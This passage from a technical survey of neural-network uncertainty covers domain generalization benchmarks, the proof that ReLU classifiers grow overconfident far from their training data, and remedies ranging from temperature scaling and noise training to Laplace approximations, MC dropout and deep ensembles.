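Changes in the proportions of known groups are easier to handle than entirely new sources of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods on new sources with DomainBed, their collection of seven image datasets. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained on three of these four sources, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each source had been the test set. Group DRO treated each training source as a group.

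Across 45,900 networks trained with nine methods, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and group DRO averaged 65.5%. About three quarters of the difference came from one dataset, DomainNet, where the scores were 41.2% and 33.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ordinary training's strong results partly to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning. They also insist that a method specify how to choose its settings, because developers have no validation data from the new source.

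These results suggest that developers should not expect group DRO to help at a new hospital merely because they trained on several others. A low worst-case loss over mixtures of photographs, paintings and cartoons implies nothing about the loss on sketches, which lie outside that set of mixtures. The results are not evidence against group DRO when only the proportions of the groups change.

In later comparisons, newer training methods improved accuracy only modestly. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training and 86.4% for SAGM, one of the stronger newer methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 95.0% to 96.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on captioned images. Better features thus made a larger difference than a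 better training objective, but CLIP's pretraining data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so these kinds of images may not have been new to it.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With frozen features, its method beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS and ordinary training scored 95.1%. Photographs are an easy test for a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the difference between methods may remain larger for sketches.

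DRO changes the weights a network learns, but the network is still deterministic. A network trained on Waterbirds with group DRO has a low worst-group loss over four combinations of bird and background. It has no output to indicate that an image, such as a photograph of a shoe, belongs to none of the four groups.

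## Why a ReLU network stays confident far from its training data

Low confidence is the only sign a deterministic network gives that an input is unfamiliar. ReLU networks, the most common type, do not give this sign for very distant inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

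### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum t of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, t). If t is positive, the unit is on and passes t along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. Its logits are then

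f(x) = Vx + a

where the matrix V has one row v_k for each class k. N hidden units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. Convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling do not change this.

For an input x and a growing factor α, the point αx moves along a ray from the origin. The proof has three steps.

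1. The ray ends up in one region for good. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back, and since there are finitely many regions, it changes region only finitely often.
2. In the last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over another class l is α(v_k* − v_l)·x + a_k* − a_l, which grows in proportion to α once α is large.
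3. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows. Two classes with identical rows could share the largest v_k·x, and the gap between their outputs would then not grow as x is scaled up. If the rows differ, ties occur only in exceptional directions, which is why the theorem is stated for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network.

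A network with one input x and one hidden unit h = max(0, x) shows both cases. Let the logits of its two classes be 0.5h and 0. For positive x, the difference between the logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, so the confidence is 0.62 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.99995 at x = 20. For negative x, h is 0 and both rows of V are zero, so the confidence stays at 0.5 however far x moves.

If all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, a confidence of 0.99995 at 20 comes from extending a straight line and has no support in the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost regions extend indefinitely because there are no data outside the training region to prompt further boundaries.

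An input can be far away in this sense without looking strange. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some of the inputs grow. Its example is a patient with brain scans and disease scores from 2005 to 2008 who wants a prediction from a scan taken in 2025. The scan may be ordinary, but its date is far outside the earlier range. Inputs that stay fixed only add a constant to each unit's sum, so the proof still works for the others. The proof also requires the rows of V to differ in the entries for the growing inputs, since a network that ignores the date has the same confidence at every date. Hoffmann and Klein reduce the overconfidence by averaging predictions over possible weights for the last layer.

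Using several networks does not guarantee high uncertainty scores far from the training data. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), several common uncertainty scores for a set of ReLU networks also converge to fixed values as an input feature becomes extreme.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

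p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Developers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

This works well on data from the training distribution. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single number, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-back data.

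But temperature scaling cannot remove the high confidence far from the data, because the lead still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant. In the one-unit example, with T = 2 the confidence reaches 0.993 at a distance of 20 instead of 10. Keeping it at 0.9 at a distance of 1,000 would require a T of about 228, and the confidence at a distance of 10 would then be 0.505. A temperature high enough for distant inputs makes the confidence on familiar ones useless. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because distant inputs get high confidence.

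### Classifiers that become uncertain far away

Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers do become uncertain at a distance. A radial-basis-function network computes the logit of class k as

f_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the sum runs over the training inputs x_l, the c_kl are learned coefficients, and γ determines how quickly the influence of a training input fades. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

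Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, beyond a distance of 2.6 all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11. Making the coefficients a hundred times larger extends this distance only to 3.4. Hein and colleagues regard obtaining a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

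### Training on noise

Because the theorem concerns unlimited distances, Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on actual images, comparing ordinary training with two methods that train a network to give low confidence on noise.

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images. Some are training images with shuffled pixels, and others are random pixels. CEDA blurs both kinds and then restores the contrast. An extra term in the loss penalises high confidence on these images. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalises confidence on the altered image.

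The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. None of the other images in the table belongs to these classes. "Adversarial noise" is noise altered as in ACET, but with a more thorough search.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
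| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA removed the network's confidence on plain noise, but only ACET reduced it much on adversarial noise. Both methods also made the network less confident about images of house numbers. At a confidence threshold that 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images pass, 78% of the house numbers passed after ordinary training and 12% after ACET. The test error stayed at about 9%. Neither method made the network less confident about images of classrooms or the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training images than noise does.

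Hein and colleagues then tested the theorem by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45.3 after ACET, so the network still became overconfident, but farther from the data. The effect varied greatly between datasets. On handwritten digits, ACET raised the median factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which solves the problem for practical purposes. On CIFAR-100, the median was 9.9 with or without ACET.

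Scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have an upper limit. When Hein and colleagues cut the values off at that limit, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, while the network trained with ACET was that confident on only 3.4% of them. At a scaling factor of 8.1, the cut-off sets about 88% of the random values to the maximum, so the images are mostly saturated. A broken or overexposed camera might produce similar images, but a change of hospital or season would not.

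### An extra class with a squared logit

Another approach is to add a "none of the above" class and train it on unrelated images. This alone does not prevent overconfidence on distant inputs, because the new class's logit is also a straight line in the last region, and an ordinary class's logit may rise more steeply.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the extra class a logit that grows faster. The ordinary logits are w_k·G(x) + b_k, where G(x) is the vector of features in the network's last hidden layer. The extra logit is w·G(x)² + b, where each feature is squared separately and all the entries of w are positive. Doubling large features roughly doubles the ordinary logits but quadruples the extra one, so the extra class eventually has the largest logit in almost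 every direction.

The distance at which the extra class has the largest logit depends on training. Suppose that at distance d the leading ordinary logit is 0.5d, the other is 0 and the extra logit is 0.01d² − 3. The extra logit becomes the largest at a distance of about 55. At a distance of 20, the network's confidence in an ordinary class is still 0.9998. To reduce the distance at which the extra class takes over, Rashid and colleagues train that class on 300,000 random images.

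The table compares their method with a plain extra class and with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability on the same auxiliary images. Each figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary test images. The scaled noise is random noise multiplied by 10,000, and its results were the same for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last two columns are averages over six sets of images and noise with normal pixel values.

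| Method | Scaled noise | Six other sets, CIFAR-10 network | Six other sets, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Plain extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Squared extra class | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The squared logit prevents high confidence far from the training data, as intended. On inputs with normal pixel values, a plain extra class does about as well, so the improvement there comes from adding the class and training it on unrelated images. Rashid and colleagues also measured calibration on images that still had a correct label. A fine-tuned version of their method had the lowest ECE on digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, but outlier exposure did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

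### Transformers and other activation functions

Many newer networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits after such a step stay bounded however large the input is, so the confidence cannot approach 1. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it rescales values using statistics from the training data, and a distant input can still produce values far larger than any in training.

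A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident far from its training data. For example, a two-class network whose logits never differ by more than 10 can still have a confidence of 0.99995 on every distant input. Saturating activation functions, which level off for large inputs, have the same weakness because the outputs approach constants that may correspond to high confidence.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses such networks when they are infinitely wide, predict a number and are trained until they converge. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed limit at any distance from the training data. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The first result also holds for almost all popular activation functions. The limit depends on how training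 proceeds, though, because other parameter settings that fit the data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

In one experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for a network without it, although the two were nearly equal on smaller proteins. Ziomek and colleagues note that a stable prediction can still be wrong, because sometimes the correct prediction continues a trend. They also cite experiments by Kang and colleagues (2023) in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar data, rather than towards extreme predictions.

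### Logits that grow during training

The theorem does not explain why the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on images of house numbers, which have normal pixel values. In most real shifts, too, the test inputs are not far from the training data. Overconfidence in these cases more likely comes from logits growing late in training, which Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence on familiar data.

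*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast the logits grow in linear classifiers that can classify every training example correctly. The logits keep growing for as long as training continues, because larger weights always lower the loss of such a classifier.

The smallest margin, m, grows more slowly as training continues. When m is large, the slope of the loss is about exp(−m). If m grows at that rate, dm/dt = exp(−m), and m is roughly ln t after a training time t in suitable units. If a new input lies on the wrong side of the boundary, half as far from it as the nearest training example, and only the size of the weights changes, the classifier keeps misclassifying that input with increasing confidence.

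| Training time | Confidence on the nearest training example | Confidence in the mistake | Loss on the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 6.9 |

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports the same pattern in a deep network. Its test loss rose late in training entirely because of misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

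Further training can still improve accuracy, because the boundary keeps turning towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Soudry and colleagues prove that its distance from that position typically shrinks only as 1/ln t.

Their theorem applies to plain gradient descent on linear classifiers, and Lyu and Li (2020) extended it to a class of deep networks. An L2 penalty stops the weights from growing. Guo and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to choose too weak a penalty. The weights' growth may also explain why temperature scaling works so well on familiar data. If the main fault is that all the logits are too large, dividing them by one number corrects it.

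Extreme confidence remains common. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of classifiers that companies might offer as online services, the median confidence of a CIFAR-10 network exceeded 0.99999. With two classes, that confidence requires the larger logit to lead the other by about 11.5. A high median is not necessarily a fault, since most of the predictions may be right. Some inputs also had much smaller leads, with between 2.4% and 13.4% of them, depending on the dataset, below 1.

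Overconfidence has causes besides large networks and long training. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with few parameters and a large dataset. It also cites Minderer and colleagues, who found that architecture affected calibration more than network size did, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

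## Averaging over networks: Bayesian methods and ensembles

The one-unit network in the previous section had a slope of 0.5. On training inputs between −3 and 3, slopes of 0.2 or −0.1 may fit the labels almost as well. At a distance of 1, the three slopes give the first class probabilities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48. At a distance of 20, they give 0.99995, 0.98 and 0.12. Bayesian methods and ensembles average the predictions of many such networks instead of relying on one.

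### The posterior and the predictive integral

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over its weights before training. The usual choice is an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each weight. Given the training data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(θ|D) = p(θ) Π p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) / p(D)

The posterior is high for weights that the prior allows and that give the training labels a high probability. The prediction for a new input x averages over all of them:

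p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Ordinary training with an L2 penalty finds the peak of this posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, therefore describe a deterministic network as a Bayesian one that puts all its probability on a single setting of the weights. In their view, leaving out epistemic uncertainty in this way is the fundamental reason for poor calibration. On familiar data, though, temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network without averaging over networks.

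In the cows and camels example, shape and background both identify the animal in every training photograph. Suppose the integral averages two networks, one using only shape and the other only background, and each predicts with a confidence of 0.99. Both give the training labels the same probability, so if the prior favours neither network, each has a posterior probability of one half. For a cow on grass, both give "cow" a probability of 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. For a cow on sand, the shape network gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 and the background network gives it 0.01, so the average is 0.5. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, but it does not identify which network is right.

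One labelled photograph of a cow on sand would raise the shape network's posterior probability to 0.99, because that network gives the label "cow" 99 times the probability that the background network does. The averaged probability of "cow" for the next cow on sand would then be 0.98.

Averaging over networks is useful as a warning only if some of their predictions disagree. In Howe's simulation of selection bias, the predictions of the uncorrected networks did not disagree.

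### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, it is H[p] = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a probability of 0.5 on each of two classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H[p(y|x, D)] = E[H[p(y|x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average of each network's own entropy over the posterior. The second, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is how much knowing the right weights would reduce the uncertainty about the label on average. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. In the usual formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, expected entropy is the aleatoric part and mutual information is the epistemic part.

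Here are two examples with two equally probable networks:

| Photograph | Probabilities of "cow" | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Animal too blurred to identify | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows have the same averaged confidence. More photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds would help reduce the uncertainty in the first row, but reducing it in the second requires a sharper image. A deterministic network has zero mutual information for every input, however unfamiliar.

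### Laplace approximations

A network may have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the predictive integral exactly. Most methods replace it with an average over S sampled networks, (1/S) Σ p(y|x, θₛ), and differ in how they obtain the samples. The Laplace approximation obtains them from a network that has already finished training:

1. Take the trained weights θ_MAP.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ_MAP.
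3. Replace the posterior with a normal distribution with mean θ_MAP and covariance H⁻¹.
4. Sample weights from this distribution and average the predictions.

The variance is small where the loss curves steeply, because a small change in the weights there makes the fit much worse. For a single weight, a second derivative of 4 gives a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A weight that the data do not constrain at all keeps its prior variance. According to *Laplace Redux* (2021), the same calculation gives an estimate of p(D), which developers can use to choose settings.

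*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that the size of the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. The Hessian of ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights, would have about 125 trillion entries and take up 500 terabytes. Developers can keep only the diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights, or use a Kronecker factorisation, which approximates each layer's block by a product of two small matrices. The least demanding option is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. With two classes, the last layer of ResNet-152 needs a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. With k > 2 classes, the matrix has k times as many rows and columns.

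Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed these versions on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Time to fit after training | Time to predict the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | None | 1.2 s |
| Laplace, last layer | 23.0 s | 1.7 s |
| Laplace, all layers, diagonal | 22.9 s | 100.0 s |
| Laplace, all layers, Kronecker | 78.1 s | 151.0 s |

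The all-layer versions ran the whole network once for each of 20 sampled sets of weights. The last-layer version computes an image's features once and samples only the last layer's weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that some all-layer versions avoid sampling by treating the network as linear in its weights, which gives a closed-form prediction in a single pass.

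All these versions describe only networks close to one trained solution. If a very different set of weights fits the data equally well, a Laplace approximation leaves it out.

### Variational inference

Variational inference learns the spread of the weights during training. The developer chooses a family of simple distributions q(θ), usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and then looks for the member closest to the posterior. Nobody can compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior directly, because it involves p(D). But the following identity holds:

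log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence by the same amount. Each training step samples weights from q, estimates the ELBO on a small batch, and adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every weight. The method stores two numbers per weight and needs one pass per sampled network at prediction time. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the popularity of the small-batch version to its scalability on graphics processors and compatibility with standard software.

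Treating the weights as independent usually understates the uncertainty. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a normal posterior. The best independent approximation gives each weight 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times its true variance. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, its variance is a tenth of the true value.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets each hidden unit to zero with probability p at every step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps dropping units at random during prediction. A developer runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and averages the outputs. This needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but each prediction takes 50 passes instead of one.

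Gal and Ghahramani presented MC dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) disputes this. Dropping units from a network with N hidden units can produce at most 2^N versions of it, so dropout assigns zero probability to every other setting of the weights, including the true one. The resulting distribution has several peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and its spread depends on the dropout rate p, which is arbitrary.

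In the one-unit network, the averaged confidence far from the data depends strongly on p. With p = 0.5, suppose the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, giving a mean of 0.5. Far from the data, half of the versions give a probability of 0.5 and half give nearly 1, so the averaged confidence approaches 0.75. With p = 0.1 and the same mean slope, it approaches 0.95. This calculation does not depend on the number of training examples, whereas a posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Developers can tune p on held-back data, but those data come from the training distribution.

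*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compares the method with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, both in gaps within the training range and beyond it. It concludes that the method's uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself, without assuming that it has a simple shape. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a surface whose height U(θ) is the negative log posterior.

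1. Draw a random momentum r for the ball, with one normally distributed number per weight.
2. Follow its motion for L small steps of size ε. Each step changes r by −(ε/2)∇U(θ), then θ by εr, then r again by −(ε/2)∇U(θ).
3. Compute the total energy U(θ) + ½‖r‖² before and after. Exact motion would keep it constant, but finite steps introduce an error. If the energy has risen by Δ, accept the new weights with probability exp(−Δ), and otherwise keep the old ones. If it has not risen, always accept.
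4. Repeat from step 1.

In the long run, the share of samples in any region of weight space equals that region's posterior probability. The method takes a lot of computation because each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. With L = 100 steps per sample, drawing 1,000 samples takes about 100,000 passes through the data, while an ordinary training run might take a few hundred. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) add in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that older samplers were difficult to configure and often got stuck in regions of low probability.

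### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, developers use an existing training algorithm to train M networks from different random starts, then average their predicted probabilities. Training time, memory and prediction time grow in proportion to M, which *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes as a serious obstacle on devices with little memory. The networks do not depend on one another, so developers can train them in parallel.

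Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles make better use of a small number of samples than most Bayesian methods do. Training from one random start leads to one basin, a region of weights around a low point of the loss. Networks in the same basin tend to make similar predictions, so a second sample from it adds little to the average. An ensemble trains from several random starts, so its networks can come from different basins and differ more in their predictions.

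Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem, where 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a nearly exact predictive distribution. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that distribution. Variational inference was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of training inputs, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. They also combined the two ideas in MultiSWAG, which fits a normal distribution around each member of an ensemble and samples 20 networks from each. It takes no longer to train than an ordinary ensemble, but its predictions take more computation.

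### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov call a deep ensemble an approximate Bayesian average. In their view, the aim is to compute the predictive integral accurately, which does not require samples from the posterior.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, reject the label "Bayesian" for deep ensembles. They prove that, with enough training, the probability that a member ends at a given local minimum equals the share of random starts that lead there, which need not match the posterior. Suppose that 70% of random starts lead to a narrow minimum with 10% of the posterior probability, and the rest lead to a wide one with 90%. About seven in ten members will end at the narrow minimum. If only those members predict "cow", their 70% share of the vote is not the posterior probability of a cow.

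Langevin sampling draws networks from the posterior by adding random noise of the right size to every training step. Wild and colleagues built ensembles this way, but on eight regression datasets they did not consistently beat ordinary ensembles. A toy problem with 2,000 local minima suggested why. Of the 20 ensemble members, 16 were alone in their minimum, and the noise moved each member around its own minimum but not to another. With so few samples, neither kind of ensemble represents the posterior well.

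Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by learning the prior from the training data along with q. The ELBO is then highest when the prior equals q and q contains only weights that give the training labels the highest possible probability. These weights all fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. The ensemble's average is therefore an exact Bayesian average under a prior concentrated on the ensemble's members.

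The proof is correct under its assumptions, including that every ensemble member reaches the highest possible likelihood. But a prior concentrated on one trained network satisfies the same two conditions, so a deterministic network would also count as Bayesian. The argument therefore does not explain why an ensemble should do better than one of its members. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) takes a more conservative approach, approximating the posterior with normal distributions that developers can compute from a trained ensemble.

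### Bounded confidence far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues use a formula for the averaged confidence to determine whether averaging prevents the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for distant inputs. Their analysis covers two-class ReLU networks with a normal distribution over the weights.

Let φ be the vector of features that enter the last layer, and w the last layer's weights. The logit is a = w·φ, and the probability of the first class is the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). If w is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, then a is normal with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The predictive integral becomes

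∫ σ(a) N(a | m, v) da

This has no exact solution, but Φ(λa) closely resembles σ(a), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4 and that of Φ(λa) is λ/√(2π), so the slopes match if λ² = π/8. Now Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z, independent of a, is below λa. The difference Z − λa is normal with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so its probability of being negative is

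Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v))

Replacing Φ(λ·) with σ again gives

p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + (π/8)v))

Averaging therefore divides the logit by √(1 + (π/8)v), where v is the logit's variance across networks. This divisor grows with the disagreement between networks, whereas temperature scaling divides the logit by the same number for every input.

If the slope of the one-unit network has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, then for positive x the logit has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5x.

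| Distance x | Mean logit | Standard deviation of logit | Confidence, fixed network | Confidence, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0.83 |

The averaged confidence levels off because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance. For large v, the 1 under the square root no longer matters, and the scaled logit approaches m / √((π/8)v), which here is always 1.6. Another way to see this is that, far enough out, each sampled network is almost certain of one class or the other, depending on the sign of its slope. The slope is positive in 84% of the networks, so the exact average approaches 0.84. (The formula gives 0.83 because it is an approximation.)

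Confidence would fall to one half only if the standard deviation grew faster than the mean. A later correction achieves this by adding a variance that grows with the cube of the distance. Without this correction, the averaged network is more confident at a distance of 20, where it has no data, than at a distance of 1.

The general proof uses the same fact as Hein and colleagues' theorem, that a ray eventually stays in one linear region. There, every feature grows in proportion to the distance or stays constant. For a last-layer approximation, the confidence in the limit is at most

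σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min))

where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The bound is below 1 but may be very close to it. If the slope's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the formula would give a limit of 0.9997.

The theorem holds even if the normal distribution approximates the true posterior poorly, as long as the weights vary in every direction. It also covers uncertainty in all the layers, but only under a further assumption, because the logit is then no longer linear in the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the logit with a linear approximation around the mean weights, which may be inaccurate if the weights vary widely.

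The formula also explains why a Laplace approximation keeps the decision boundary of a two-class network. The approximation's mean is the trained network's weights, so m is the original logit. Dividing m by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Monte Carlo dropout doesn't guarantee this. The proof doesn't cover networks with more than two classes, and for those Kristiadi and colleagues averaged over sampled weights instead of using the formula. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) uses a multi-class version of the formula.

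### Measured confidence with Laplace approximations

Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of easily confused classes, then tested them on random noise multiplied by 100. On a CIFAR-10 pair, the fixed network's average confidence on the noise was 98.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6%. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to 50.6%, almost the minimum of 50%. But it also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. Accuracy on those images is the same in both cases, so at most one of these two averages can match it.

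The drop on ordinary images comes from the choice of prior variance. A larger prior variance lowers confidence both near the data and far from it. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance after training, using a criterion that favored accurate probabilities on held-out images and low confidence on random noise. The results on scaled noise are therefore partly due to this tuning.

The next table gives average confidence for networks with ten classes, where the minimum is 10%. The noise is multiplied by 2,000.

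| Training data | Test images | Fixed network | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 74.5% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

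Treating only the last layer as uncertain is not always enough. On the digits, it left the network almost certain about distant noise. The distribution over that layer's weights may have been too narrow, as in the example with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Averaging lowered the confidence on house numbers but barely made them easier to detect, because it lowered the confidence on CIFAR-10 images too. Detection depends on house numbers getting lower confidence than CIFAR-10 images. In randomly chosen pairs with one of each, the house number got the lower confidence 95.8% of the time with the fixed network and 96.4% with the last-layer approximation. On scaled noise, the same measure rose from 10.9% to 100%.

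### Faster sampling in 2025 and 2026

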